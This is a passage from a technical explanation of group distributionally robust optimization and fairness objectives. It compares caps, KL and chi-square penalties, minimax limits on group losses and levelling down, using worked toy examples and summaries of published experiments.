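The effect of a uniform cap depends on how the designer draws the groups. Suppose C's failing group is divided into four smaller groups, perhaps by age, and the loss is 0.80 on each. The predictions are unchanged, but four of the 13 groups now have a loss of 0.80. C's top-4 average rises from 0.2375 to 0.80, which moves C from ahead of A to far behind it. The same split raises B's top-4 average from 0.1175 to 0.32, which puts A ahead of B again.

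Fixing the fraction of groups instead of k helps only partly. With α = 0.4 and 13 groups, the cap is 1/5.2, or about 0.19. The four failing groups can together receive 77% of the weight, and C scores 0.63.

The repair is to make each group's cap proportional to its size. Let p_i be group i's share in the reference mix, the group weights that the designer takes as normal. The condition becomes

q_i ≤ p_i/α for every group i.

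The worst case over these weights is the CVaR with tail share α when group i has probability p_i. With ten equal groups and α = 0.4, each cap is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, as before. After the split, each of the four small groups has a share of 0.025 and a cap of 0.0625. Their combined weight can be at most 0.25, so C's score stays at 0.2375.

These caps can fall outside the family of Soma and colleagues, which requires the set to contain equal weights. Equal weights for the 13 groups would be about 0.077 each, above the small groups' cap of 0.0625. But the set always contains the reference mix, so the score is never below the average loss on that mix.

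Splitting a group can still raise the score if the parts have different losses. It should, because the designer learns something about the model, such as that the 0.80 loss is an average of 0.60 for younger people and 1.00 for older people. A split can never lower the score, because the adversary can divide the group's old weight among its parts in proportion to their sizes, which respects the new caps and gives the same sum.

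But finer groups are not always more informative. At the extreme, each person is a separate group. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the worst-off fraction α of people includes everyone the model gets wrong, or as many of them as fit. The score is then the overall error rate divided by α, or 1 if that is smaller. With α = 0.4, A scores 0.75, C about 0.31 and B about 0.19, the same order as their average losses. The objective no longer distinguishes a model that concentrates its errors in one group from one that spreads the same number evenly. Size-weighted caps protect the groups that the designer lists, so the designer still has to choose groups that matter.

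### Choosing α from the expected shift

The condition q_i ≤ p_i/α can be read as a forecast that no group will ever be more than 1/α times as common as in the reference mix, or 2.5 times when α = 0.4. If the forecast holds and each group's loss stays the same, the average loss in any deployment will be at most the score. A developer could then promise an average loss of at most 0.1175 for B, 0.2375 for C and 0.30 for A.

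To set α from the shift they expect, a developer can:

1. write down each group's share p_i in the reference mix;
2. estimate the largest share s_i that the group could reach in any deployment, from records of existing sites or from plans for new ones;
3. compute the ratio s_i/p_i for every group;
4. set α to one divided by the largest ratio.

Suppose each group makes up 10% of the reference mix and could make up at most 25% of a clinic's patients. The largest ratio of clinic share to reference share is then 2.5, so α is 0.4 and C beats A. If 40% of a planned clinic's patients would come from group 10, the ratio rises to 4 and α falls to 0.25. C then scores 0.35 and loses to A, while B scores 0.158. If some clinic might serve only group 10, α has to be 0.1, which restores the ordinary worst-case objective. A developer who promises the lowest possible ceiling at single-group sites therefore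 cannot use a cap to justify choosing B over A.

The largest ratio may come from a single group. If group 3 could grow fourfold but no other group could more than double, a developer who used a single α of 0.25 would also be guarding against fourfold growth in group 10, which nobody expects. The developer can instead cap each q_i at its own s_i. With group 10 capped at 0.20, C scores 0.20 instead of 0.35.

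The cap can leave small groups with very little weight. Waterbirds on land made up 1.2% of the bird classifier's training images, so α = 0.4 would cap their weight at 2.9%, and a model could misclassify nearly all of them with little effect on its score. For them to reach a quarter of the weight, α would have to be about 0.047. A developer who cares equally about the four kinds of image can use equal weights as the reference mix, which raises the cap at α = 0.4 to 62.5%. If someone later splits one of the groups, the parts must share that group's quarter of the reference mix, or the splitting problem returns.

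The same ratio determines how much protection each group gets. A group with a share of at least α can receive all the weight, so its loss cannot exceed the score. For a smaller group, if losses cannot be negative, the loss can be as high as α/p_i times the score. With α = 0.4 and a score of 0.2375, the loss on a group with a 10% share could be as high as 0.95.

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use this relationship to explain how CVaR can help when the training data has no group labels. The cap then applies to individual examples, and if α is close to the smallest group's share, the CVaR score is an upper limit on the worst group's loss. They tune α in their experiments.

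When the aim is fairness, α sets how much the other groups must gain before the developer accepts a higher loss on the worst one, and the developer needs to justify it in those terms rather than as a forecast. A developer who would never accept model C's loss of 0.80 on group 10 cannot rule it out through α alone, because for any α above 0.1, some model with that loss can beat a uniform model whose loss is high enough.

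Treated as a forecast, a cap also sets an exact cutoff that few developers could justify. With α = 0.4, the objective fully counts a clinic where group 10 makes up 25% of the patients but excludes one where it makes up 26%.

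## Penalising weights that stray from a reference mix

A penalty removes that cutoff. The adversary may choose any group weights, but pays more as they move away from the reference mix p. The objective becomes

the maximum, over q in the simplex, of q_1 R_1 + … + q_m R_m − λ D(q, p).

D is a divergence, a measure of difference that is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, and λ sets its price. The most common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

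KL(q, p) = q_1 log(q_1/p_1) + … + q_m log(q_m/p_m),

with natural logarithms. If ten groups have equal reference weights, moving all the weight to one of them costs λ log 10, or about 2.3λ.

### The adversary's weights

With the KL penalty, the adversary's best reply is q*_i = p_i exp(R_i/λ)/Z, where Z is the sum of p_j exp(R_j/λ) over all groups j.

1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives R_i = λ log(q*_i/p_i) + λ log Z.
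2. Substituting this into the weighted sum of losses and subtracting the penalty leaves λ log Z − λ KL(q, q*), whatever q is.
3. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two arguments are equal, so the adversary chooses q = q*.

The objective therefore equals

λ log(p_1 exp(R_1/λ) + … + p_m exp(R_m/λ)).

*DuetMoE* (2026), which concerns medical image analysis, uses the same identity to reweight patients within a subgroup.

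The penalty strength λ determines where the objective falls between the maximum and the average group loss. If group j, with reference share p_j, has the largest loss M, the objective lies between M − λ log(1/p_j) and M, so it tends to M as λ goes to zero. When λ is large, the objective is approximately the average loss plus the variance of the group losses divided by 2λ, so it tends to the average as λ grows.

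Every group with a positive reference share keeps some weight. A small rise in R_i raises the objective by q*_i times that amount, so a model that dominates another always gets a strictly better score.

*Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2020) studies the same formula with t = 1/λ and also allows negative t, which moves the objective from the average towards the smallest loss. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (2021) notes that statistics, optimization and information theory have long used variants of the formula. According to *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning* (2022), a positive t in the group version encourages fairness and a negative t gives robustness to outlier groups. A negative t can hide a real failure, just as leaving out the worst group can. At t = −10, models B and C would score 0.060 and 0.061.

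### The ten groups under a penalty

With equal reference weights, model A scores 0.30 at every λ because its loss is the same on every group. Models B and C both have a loss of 0.05 on nine groups, but on the tenth B has a loss of 0.32 and C has a loss of 0.80.

| λ | Score of B | Score of C | Group 10's weight under B | Group 10's weight under C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.308 | 0.788 | 100% | 100% |
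| 0.05 | 0.207 | 0.685 | 96% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.137 | 0.570 | 62% | 99.5% |
| 0.3 | 0.091 | 0.275 | 21% | 58% |
| 1 | 0.081 | 0.156 | 13% | 19% |

B overtakes A once λ exceeds about 0.0087, and C overtakes A once λ exceeds about 0.27. Between those values, which differ by a factor of about 30, the ranking is B, A, C.

A cap uses only the order of the losses, so it gives group 10 the same weight under B as under C. Under the penalty, the weight also depends on the size of the loss. At λ = 0.1, group 10 gets 62% of the weight when its loss is 0.32 and nearly all of it when its loss is 0.80.

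The penalty also limits how high one group's loss can be. Since p_i exp(R_i/λ) is one term of Z, no group's loss can exceed the model's score by more than λ log(1/p_i). For ten equal groups and λ = 0.1, this margin is 0.23, so any model that beats A has a loss below 0.53 on every group. The margin grows slowly as groups get smaller. For waterbirds on land, with a reference share of 1.2%, it would be about 0.44. Under a size-weighted cap with α = 0.4, the loss on such a group could be more than 30 times the score.

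The penalty also works better when several groups are slightly worse off. The model with a loss of 0.32 on two groups ranks below A under the top-2 average, but with the penalty it scores 0.183 at λ = 0.1 and beats A for any λ above about 0.012.

For the 16 coins that share one prediction, λ = 0.1 gives a prediction of 0.76. The fair coin gets 38% of the weight. Its loss is 0.318, while the other fifteen have an average loss of 0.094. This solution is between the top-2 and top-5 solutions, but all sixteen coins now affect the prediction.

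Sensitivity to large losses is a drawback when nothing can reduce them. In the example of 100 equally weighted groups, where 3 are stuck at a loss of 0.9, cutting the loss on the other 97 from 0.3 to 0.1 lowers the penalised score by only 0.007 at λ = 0.1. The average loss of the five worst groups would fall by 0.08. The penalised score still ranks the better model first, but training would put little weight on improving the ordinary groups. A developer who suspects that some groups are noisier than others should therefore subtract a baseline from each group's loss before applying the penalty.

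### A ball of fixed radius

The designer can replace the penalty with a hard limit on how far the weights q can stray from the reference mix p. The adversary can then choose any weights in the ball KL(q, p) ≤ ρ without penalty.

For fixed losses, the two methods produce the same weights if the designer matches λ to ρ. The worst case over the ball equals

the minimum, over λ > 0, of λρ + λ log(p_1 exp(R_1/λ) + … + p_m exp(R_m/λ)),

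and the λ that attains the minimum is the matching penalty. *DuetMoE* shows that the match is unique up to a certain radius. With n equally weighted items, m of which tie for the largest loss, that radius is log(n/m). A larger ball simply gives the maximum.

The λ that matches a given radius depends on the losses, however, so a fixed radius behaves differently from a fixed λ. A radius of 0.81 lets group 10 reach 62% of the weight under both B and C, which corresponds to λ = 0.1 for B but λ = 0.28 for C. The scores are 0.218 for B and 0.517 for C. As with a cap, a higher loss on group 10 raises the score without raising the group's weight.

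A ball limits the mix's total departure from the reference, rather than the growth of each group as a cap does, so it is more natural when the developer has a forecast of how far the mix will shift. A clinic with 40% of its patients in group 10, and the rest spread evenly, is at a KL distance of 0.31 from equal weights, so a ball of that radius includes the clinic and every mix equally close to the reference. To include every mix allowed by a cap of 2.5 times the reference share, the radius must be log 2.5, or 0.92, but that ball also includes mixes in which group 10 reaches 66%.

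A penalty instead guarantees that the average loss on any mix q is at most the penalised score plus λ KL(q, p). This guarantee weakens gradually as q moves away from the reference mix p.

### The chi-square ball and negative weights

The chi-square divergence is the sum of (q_i − p_i)²/p_i over the groups. Jung, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Re-weighting Based Group Fairness Regularization via Classwise Robust Optimization*, place a chi-square ball of radius ρ around equal weights and let the adversary choose negative weights as well. The worst case is then

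average loss + √(ρ × variance of the group losses).

The adversary gives group i the weight (1 + z_i√ρ)/m, where z_i is the number of standard deviations by which its loss exceeds the average. The weights therefore rise linearly with the loss instead of exponentially. Group 10's loss is three standard deviations above the average under both B and C, so it gets the same weight under each. At ρ = 1 that weight is 40%, and the scores are 0.158 for B, 0.300 for A and 0.350 for C.

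With a chi-square penalty, as with KL, the weights respond to the size of the failure. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (Shen, Lin and Wang, 2026) subtracts η/2 times the squared distance from equal weights, which is a chi-square penalty up to a constant factor. At η = 1, group 10 would get 34% of the weight under B and 78% under C. If η is small enough, this penalty gives some groups zero weight, which the KL penalty never does.

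Negative weights reward a model for doing worse on some groups. In the ten-group example, they appear once ρ exceeds 9. At ρ = 16, group 10 has a weight of 1.3 and each of the others has −0.033. Raising B's loss on the nine easy groups from 0.05 to 0.31 then improves its score from 0.401 to 0.323. The two models tie under the worst-case objective, but the penalised objective ranks the dominated model strictly higher.

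Jung and colleagues accept negative weights because their method, FairDRO, aims for equal accuracy. They measure the largest accuracy gap between demographic groups within each true class and average it over the classes, so FairDRO uses a separate ball for each class. Their ablation changes the uncertainty set one part at a time on four tasks: predicting income (Adult), reoffending (COMPAS), age from a photograph (UTKFace) and whether a comment is toxic (CivilComments). Each cell gives the accuracy gap and then the worst-group accuracy, as percentages averaged over four runs.

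| Weights available to the adversary | Adult | COMPAS | UTKFace | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights only | 6.8 / 76.9 | 14.5 / 50.8 | 19.4 / 61.0 | 12.2 / 61.3 |
| Full simplex over all class and group pairs | 6.2 / 78.6 | 6.7 / 57.6 | 18.2 / 61.0 | 12.6 / 69.7 |
| Full simplex within each class | 5.9 / 77.7 | 6.4 / 53.6 | 14.5 / 63.8 | 9.2 / 71.5 |
| Chi-square ball within each class, no negative weights | 5.8 / 77.4 | 6.4 / 53.9 | 13.8 / 66.5 | 7.9 / 67.2 |
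| Chi-square ball within each class, negative weights allowed | 2.0 / 75.6 | 5.2 / 53.9 | 14.3 / 65.8 | 7.1 / 62.9 |

Replacing the simplex within each class by a ball without negative weights changed little on Adult and COMPAS. It raised worst-group accuracy by 2.8 points on UTKFace and lowered it by 4.3 on CivilComments. Allowing negative weights then narrowed the gap on three of the four tasks but raised worst-group accuracy on none, so a developer who cares about the worst group has little reason to allow them. On Adult, the gap shrank by 3.8 points, while worst-group accuracy fell by 1.8 and overall accuracy by 2.3. The researchers chose each method's settings by the smallest gap, subject to keeping 95% of the ordinary model's accuracy, so the comparison favours small gaps over good results for the worst group.

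### Speech and language models in 2026

*Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ for Speech Representation Learning* (Khan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) applies a KL penalty to the first stage of training a speech recogniser. In this stage the model receives unlabelled recordings with some stretches replaced by noise and predicts a code for each missing stretch. A random codebook determines the codes, and some codebooks make the task harder than others. The paper uses four codebooks and treats each as a group, so the groups are prediction tasks on the same recordings, not subsets of the data.

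They trained on about 8,100 hours of speech in five languages, then fine-tuned the model on each language with transcripts. The table gives the percentage of words the final models got wrong.

| Weights on the four codebooks | Average over five languages | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 8.9 | 18.9 |
| Worst case (λ = 0) | 9.1 | 20.0 |
| λ = 0.5 | 8.6 | 18.5 |
| λ = 1 | 8.4 | 17.7 |
| λ = 1.5 | 8.6 | 18.4 |

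All three penalised versions beat both extremes on average. Portuguese, which had only 161 hours of transcribed speech, gained the most. At λ = 0, all the weight went to the hardest codebook, even when its loss was only 0.04 above the next highest.

At one training step, the penalised weights were close to equal. Losses between 3.41 and 3.58 gave weights between 23% and 28%, as the exponential formula predicts for λ = 1. Khan and colleagues caution that they picked that step arbitrarily, to illustrate the mechanism. If the weights were similar throughout training, a small change in emphasis reduced the average error rate by half a point. Each setting has only one reported figure, so chance could account for part of that reduction. The results also measure accuracy by language, not performance on the worst codebook, so they are better evidence about the penalty's value as a training aid than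 about whether it protects a group.

In *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) study KL and chi-square penalties, mostly in theory, for a model with a single neuron. In their analysis, a positive penalty can greatly reduce the number of training steps needed for high precision. They also tried their weight update while continuing to pre-train a language model with 1.3 billion parameters on text from six domains. The baseline updated the domain weights by a DoReMi-style rule. The new version added a KL penalty and extrapolation, which pushes the weights a little further in the direction they last moved. All other training settings were the same.

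After 92.4 million tokens, average accuracy on 11 language tasks was 49.87% with the new update and 48.91% with the baseline. About two thirds of this difference came from one task, answering yes-or-no questions, where accuracy was 63.64% with the new update and 56.39% with the baseline. Without that task, the difference in average accuracy is 0.34 points. The new update did better on six tasks and worse on four, with one tie.

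Cao and colleagues call the experiment "a preliminary exploration". It changed two things at once, so it cannot show how much the penalty contributed. Average task accuracy also does not show whether the worst domain improved.

### Choosing the strength

Because no group's loss can exceed the score by more than λ log(1/p_i), a developer can set λ from the harm they are willing to accept. If they want no group's loss to be more than 0.10 higher than under a uniform model they reject, then with ten equal groups λ should be at most 0.10/log 10, or 0.043. At that value, B scores much better than A, and C scores worst.

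Another way to choose λ is to decide how much extra weight a gap in loss deserves. The weights of two groups, relative to their reference shares, differ by a factor of exp(gap/λ). If a gap of 0.10 should double a group's weight, λ is 0.10/log 2, or about 0.14. B then scores 0.113 and C scores 0.475.

Developers often tune the strength on held-out data instead. Shen and colleagues describe the usual procedure as training a model for each candidate value and keeping the one with the lowest worst-group validation loss. They propose learning the strength during training, using the same criterion. In tests on three datasets with few group labels, learning the strength η instead of fixing it at 1 raised worst-group accuracy by 0.7, 3.4 and 0.2 points and lowered average accuracy by 0.6, 0.3 and 1.1 points. Most of these differences are within the variation between the three runs per setting.

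Tuning by the worst group's loss restores the original ranking, so if one setting produces A and another produces B, the developer ends up with A. A developer who adopted the penalty to avoid choosing A needs a different validation score, such as the penalised objective at a λ fixed in advance. Shen and colleagues mention restricting the set of group weights as an alternative. Their error bound also suggests using a stronger penalty when the smallest group has few training examples, because the penalty makes the trained model more stable.

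Since λ is in the same units as the loss, it must change when the loss is rescaled. If a developer converts error rates to percentages, every gap grows a hundredfold, and keeping λ at 0.1 has the effect of λ = 0.001 on the old scale, which puts A first again. Setting λ to 10 restores the old weights. The same problem arises when a developer sums a language model's loss over a document instead of averaging it per token. Adding the same constant to every group's loss doesn't change the weights, but subtracting a different baseline from each group changes the gaps, so the developer needs to recheck λ. Gaps can also shrink during training, and at λ = 0.1 a gap of 0.5 multiplies a group's relative weight by 148, while a gap of 0.05 multiplies it by only 1.6. Caps and balls don't have this problem, because multiplying every loss by the same number leaves their weights unchanged.

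Finally, the developer should check that the penalty changes the weights. In *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification*, Johnny, Guda and colleagues (2026) tested different KL strengths on chest scans from four hospitals. The average F1 score, for which higher is better, was 0.817 with no penalty, 0.824 at a strength of 0.1, 0.726 at 0.3 and 0.835 at 0.5. They attribute the fall at 0.3 to weights that were too nearly equal, but an even stronger penalty gave the best score. In their equations, the penalty is in the loss that trains the model but not in the rule that updates the group weights. The penalty does not depend on the model's parameters, so if the code follows the equations, it had no effect and the differences came from chance. Logging the group weights at two values of λ would reveal such an error.

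## Protecting the worst group while improving the others

Baselines, caps and penalties change how much weight the worst group receives. A developer can instead treat the worst group's loss as a requirement and choose among the models that meet it. How much this helps the other groups depends on how strict the requirement is.

### Pareto and lexicographic tie-breaking

The strictest requirement is that the largest group loss be as low as any available model can make it. Martinez and colleagues also require the model to be Pareto optimal, and they call the result minimax Pareto fairness.

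*Fairness With Minimal Harm* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2019) proposed an earlier version, which picks the Pareto optimal model with the smallest gap between groups. The two versions agree when there are two groups, but can differ when there are three. Suppose one Pareto optimal model has losses of 0.10, 0.40 and 0.40, and another has losses of 0.30, 0.45 and 0.35. The second has the smaller gap, but its worst-group loss and average loss are both higher.

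Lexicographic fairness, which breaks ties in the largest loss by comparing the second-largest, then the third-largest and so on, also always selects a Pareto optimal model. If another model dominated the selected one, its sorted losses would be no larger at any rank and smaller at one or more, so the rule would have selected it instead at the first rank where the two differed.

Both rules break ties between models with the same worst-group loss, but neither changes the ranking when one model's worst-group loss is lower. Model A, with a loss of 0.30 on all ten groups, still ranks above model B, which has a loss of 0.05 on nine groups and 0.32 on the tenth.

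The rules also do not change the result for the 16 coins that share one prediction w. The fair coin's loss, 0.25 + (w − 0.5)², is lowest only at w = 0.5, so that prediction is Pareto optimal. Every coin has a loss of 0.25 there, so it is also the only prediction with the lowest maximum loss, and the lexicographic rule selects it in its first step.

Pareto optimality excludes few predictions here. Every w from 0.5 to 1 is Pareto optimal, because increasing w raises the loss on the fair coin and decreasing it raises the loss on the coin that always gives 1. A stricter standard, proper efficiency, which Arthur Geoffrion introduced in 1968, also requires a finite limit on the rate at which some groups gain as others lose. It excludes w = 0.5 but allows w = 0.5001, so in practice it changes almost nothing. Martinez and colleagues suggest limiting the ratio between group weights when that rate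 matters. If no coin can have more than ten times the weight of another, the prediction cannot fall below 0.758. At 0.758, the loss is 0.317 on the fair coin and averages 0.095 on the other fifteen.

Protecting the worst group can make a model much less accurate on better-off groups. In the 2019 paper, Martinez and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of seven kinds of skin lesion and treated each diagnosis as a group. Compared with standard training, their method raised accuracy on melanoma from 32.7% to 53.8% but lowered it on ordinary moles, which made up 81% of the images, from 96.0% to 83.5%. A simpler method, sampling every diagnosis equally often, reached 48.1% on melanoma and 90.9% on moles. Its worst-group accuracy was 33.3%, compared with 51.9% for Martinez and colleagues' method, but the 33.3% comes from a diagnosis with only 0.5% of the images.

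Lexicographic fairness also needs some tolerance, because the lowest maximum group loss can't be found exactly from a finite sample. In *Lexicographically Fair Learning*, Diana and colleagues accept a model if, for some set of small tolerances, it is close to the best at every step. To make the search tractable, they limit the sum of any two group losses instead of the second-largest loss. Two models with group losses (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5) both have a second-largest loss of zero, but an even mixture of them has a second-largest loss of 0.25. The sum is 0.5 for all three. With zero tolerance, limiting the sums accepts the same models as limiting the second-largest loss.

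With a tolerance of 0.01, both w = 0.5 and w = 0.6 satisfy their definition for the coins. The tolerance allows improvement on the other fifteen coins, so a developer may prefer to choose its value deliberately.

### A limit on every group's loss

In *Minimax Group Fairness*, Diana and colleagues do this by choosing the model that minimises

p_1 R_1 + … + p_m R_m, subject to R_i ≤ γ for every group i.

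The limit γ must be at least the lowest achievable maximum, or no model can meet it. If every p_i is positive, the solution is Pareto optimal, because a model that dominated it would also meet the limits and have a lower average.

In the ten-group example, only A meets a limit of 0.30 on the loss for every group. At any limit from 0.32 upwards, B also qualifies and has a lower average loss than A. At 0.31, the developer can randomly assign half the cases to A and half to B, which gives a loss of 0.31 on group 10 and 0.175 on the other nine. Model C has a loss of 0.80 on group 10, so any limit below 0.80 excludes it however well it does elsewhere, a protection that a cap on group weights does not give.

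For the coins, suppose the developer sets γ at 0.26, which is 0.01 above the lowest achievable maximum.

1. For w above 0.5, the fair coin has the largest loss, so only its limit matters.
2. The condition 0.25 + (w − 0.5)² ≤ 0.26 means that w can be at most 0.6.
3. The equally weighted average falls as w rises towards 0.903, so the best permitted prediction is w = 0.6.

The fair coin's loss rises from 0.25 to 0.26, while the average loss on the other fifteen falls from 0.25 to 0.174. Their total loss falls by 1.14, or 114 times the fair coin's increase.

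| Limit γ | Chosen w | Average loss on the other fifteen | Average loss on all sixteen | Fall in the overall average per unit of extra slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2500 | 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | unlimited |
| 0.2501 | 0.51 | 0.2415 | 0.2420 | 39 |
| 0.2600 | 0.60 | 0.1740 | 0.1794 | 3.0 |
| 0.2900 | 0.70 | 0.1180 | 0.1288 | 1.0 |
| 0.3400 | 0.80 | 0.0820 | 0.0981 | 0.3 |
| 0.4125 | 0.903 | 0.0658 | 0.0875 | 0 |

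The last column shows how fast the overall average falls as the limit is raised. At a limit of 0.26, raising it by 0.001 would lower the average by about 0.003. A developer can use this rate to decide when to stop loosening the limit.

Among models that keep every group's loss below the limit γ, only the average loss matters. Suppose γ is 0.40 and there are ten groups. One model has a loss of 0.39 on group 10 and 0.05 on each of the others, while a second has 0.10 on group 10 and 0.085 on each of the others. The first is chosen because its average is lower, 0.084 against 0.0865, even though its loss on group 10 is nearly four times as high. A developer who objects to this can keep the same limit but minimise a penalised objective instead of the plain average.

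A common limit also works badly when one group is much noisier than the rest. If no model can achieve a loss below 0.9 on a group with random labels, γ must be at least 0.9, which is too loose to protect the other groups. The developer can instead give each group its own limit, such as the lowest loss achievable on that group plus an allowance.

### Tracing the trade-off

Diana and colleagues give one algorithm for finding the lowest maximum and another for minimising the average under a limit. The first, MinimaxFair, works as follows:

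1. Start with group weights equal to the groups' shares of the data.
2. Train a model that minimises the weighted loss.
3. Multiply each group's weight by the exponential of its loss times a step size, so that badly served groups gain weight.
4. Repeat the training and reweighting. The final model picks one of the trained models at random for each prediction.

The second, MinimaxFairRelaxed, gives group k the weight p_k + λ_k, where λ_k starts at zero. After each round, λ_k rises in proportion to how far the group's loss exceeds γ. If the loss is below γ, λ_k falls, but never below zero. A group whose loss stays well below γ is therefore eventually weighted only by its size. For the coins with γ = 0.26, the solution has a λ of about 3.0 for the fair coin and zero for the others, which gives the fair coin 77% of the total weight. This λ is also the exchange rate in the table.

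The developer can trace the whole trade-off by first running MinimaxFair to find the lowest achievable value of the largest group loss, then measuring the largest group loss of the model with the best average. In the coin example, these losses are 0.25 and 0.4125. Running MinimaxFairRelaxed at several limits between them gives a curve of average loss against largest group loss. The best achievable curve is always convex because the developer can mix models at random, so the first increase in the limit lowers the average loss at least as much as any later increase of the same size.

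The guarantees are weak for small tolerances because they hold only after many rounds, and each round requires training a model. With ten groups and a tolerance of 0.01, the proofs require about 11,500 rounds for MinimaxFair and about 250 billion for MinimaxFairRelaxed. Even then, a group's loss could exceed the limit by 0.01, so the developer should check the finished model against the limits.

One experiment used linear regression to predict violent crime in 1,594 US communities, grouped by their largest racial group. MinimaxFair brought the highest mean squared error of any group to slightly under 0.02. Three groups had nearly equal errors, and mostly white communities had a slightly lower one. Loosening the limit on the worst group's error lowered the overall error along a convex curve, as it did in an experiment predicting which customers of a Portuguese bank would open a deposit account.

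They also limited the false positive rate in COMPAS, a dataset of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, used to predict reoffending within two years. The model with the lowest overall error wrongly flagged about 37% of non-reoffenders in its worst group. A limit of 5% gave an overall error of 39%, and a limit of zero gave 44%. Minimising the worst false positive rate alone would be pointless, because a model that never predicts reoffending has a rate of zero in every group.

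These results are for the training data. In a network attack detection task, the largest group error rose from 0.0022 in training to 0.0029 on held-out data, and a different group became the worst. The model would have met a limit of 0.0025 in training but exceeded it on the held-out data.

### Equal errors and levelling down

Many fairness methods aim for equal error rates across groups rather than a low error rate for the worst-off group. They can achieve this by raising error rates for better-off groups without helping anyone else, which Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call levelling down. Their example is a cancer-screening system that misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. The developer can reclassify Black patients with uncertain predictions as high risk, which catches more cancers but causes more false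 alarms. If a gap remains, the developer can close it by reclassifying some white patients as low risk, but the system will then miss more of their cancers.

Mittelstadt and colleagues trace the problem to maximising accuracy while requiring equality between groups. Changing the least certain predictions in both groups reduces accuracy only slightly, whereas raising the worse-off group to the other's level would mean changing predictions that are more likely to be right.

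The worst-case objective gives no reward for this kind of harm. Martinez and colleagues prove that its solution is at least as good for every group as any available model with equal losses:

1. Let M be the lowest achievable maximum, and let an equal-loss model have loss e on every group.
2. The largest loss of the equal-loss model is e, so e ≥ M.
3. No group's loss under the worst-case solution exceeds M, so none exceeds e.

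Diana and colleagues found that training a model to equalise group errors on the COMPAS data made every group worse off. The errors were between 0.38 and 0.39, compared with between 0.295 and about 0.325 for the worst-case model. When they predicted bicycle rentals in Seoul, with the seasons as groups, equalising the errors raised them for winter and autumn and left them unchanged for spring and summer.

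Martinez and colleagues trained models to predict deaths in intensive care from clinical notes, then applied an equalising step. They defined eight groups by combining age, ethnicity and whether the patient survived.

| Method | Accuracy over all patients | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.5% | 19.0% |
| Equal sampling of groups | 79.4% | 66.8% |
| Minimax Pareto fairness | 76.2% | 72.6% |
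| Minimax Pareto fairness, then equalising | 72.4% | 72.0% |

Equalising narrowed the largest gap between groups from 17.1 to 11.4 points, but it lowered overall accuracy by 3.8 points and did not help the worst group. The high overall accuracy of ordinary training is also less impressive than it looks, because about 89% of the patients survived, and a model that always predicted survival would therefore be about 89% accurate.

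Large image models can do even worse under equal-error methods. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) point out in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* that such models can fit every training example, so every group has zero training error and a fairness constraint has nothing to correct. The gap on new images comes from differences in how well the model generalises to each group. On a collection of celebrity photographs, strengthening a penalty on unequal true positive rates narrowed the gap but also lowered accuracy in the worst group. Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging models by their worst group's accuracy, which would expose this failure.

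The proof compares the worst-case solution only with equal-loss models, so it does not show that the solution is a good choice overall. A has equal losses and the lowest maximum loss of the three models, so both standards select it, and the proof gives no reason to reject B. Both standards also select w = 0.5 for the coins. Choosing A over B is not levelling down in the strict sense, because it lowers the tenth group's loss by 0.02. The objection to A is how much it raises the other nine groups' losses to achieve that reduction.

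The proof also requires both models to come from the same available set and both standards to use the same loss, so it does not apply if one developer equalises false negative rates and another minimises the worst overall error. It does not refute the view that equality is valuable for its own sake.

Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down can sometimes serve a further purpose. Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the courts settled whether same-sex couples could marry, as a temporary step towards extending the right. A developer could withhold a model's full accuracy to press for better service to a neglected group. But Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that such reasons rarely apply to classifiers, because detecting fewer cancers in one group does not make the model more accurate for another.

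As an alternative, they propose minimum rate constraints, which require each group's selection rate, precision or recall to be at least a set value. These constraints work like limits on group losses, but for measures where higher is better. On census data used to predict income, they raised the minimum selection rate step by step. The lower group's rate rose until it matched the higher group's, and then both rose together. Requiring equal rates while preserving accuracy had lowered the higher group's rate. A minimum rate still needs to be combined with an accuracy objective, because a model that labels every patient high risk has perfect recall in every group.

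## Training, monitoring and comparing the models

Training only approximately optimizes whichever objective a developer chooses, so the finished model may not be the one that the objective ranks first. Noisy measurements can also make it hard to tell which of two models is better.

### The group DRO algorithm

Sagawa and colleagues introduced the standard algorithm for group DRO alongside their bird experiments. It keeps a set of group weights, usually equal at the start, and repeats four steps:

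1. Pick a group at random and draw one example from it.
2. Multiply that group's weight by exp(η × the loss on the example), where η is a small step size.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they sum to one.
4. Adjust the model to reduce its loss on the example, by an amount proportional to the group's new weight.

The algorithm uses small batches instead of single examples, and a pass through the data takes less than 5% longer than in ordinary training. An earlier algorithm by Oren and colleagues picked the group with the highest average loss at every step. Raising the group weights gradually is more stable. For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues proved that the gap between the maximum group loss and its lowest achievable value shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T steps. Zhang and colleagues draw an example from every group at each step. For a given precision and m groups, their bound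 on the number of examples grows with m log m instead of m² log m, which makes it about ten times smaller for ten groups.

The algorithm does not minimise the pure maximum at every step, because the weights move gradually. If it updates all the weights at each step and the group losses stay fixed, group i's weight after t steps is proportional to exp(ηtR_i), the same as under a KL penalty of strength 1/(ηt) for departing from equal weights. For example, model B has a loss of 0.05 on nine groups and 0.32 on the tenth. With η = 0.01, group 10 has 62% of the weight after 1,000 steps and 96% after 2,000.

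In the example of the 16 coins that share one prediction w, suppose w minimises the weighted loss exactly at each step, again with η = 0.01. The prediction starts at 0.903, where the average loss is lowest, and falls towards the worst-case solution of 0.5, reaching 0.75 after about 800 steps, 0.6 after about 2,000 and 0.51 after about 14,000. A developer who stops after 2,000 steps gets an average loss of 0.174 on the fifteen biased coins, compared with 0.25 at the worst-case solution, but only by accident, since doubling η would halve all these times.

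### Projecting onto the capped simplex

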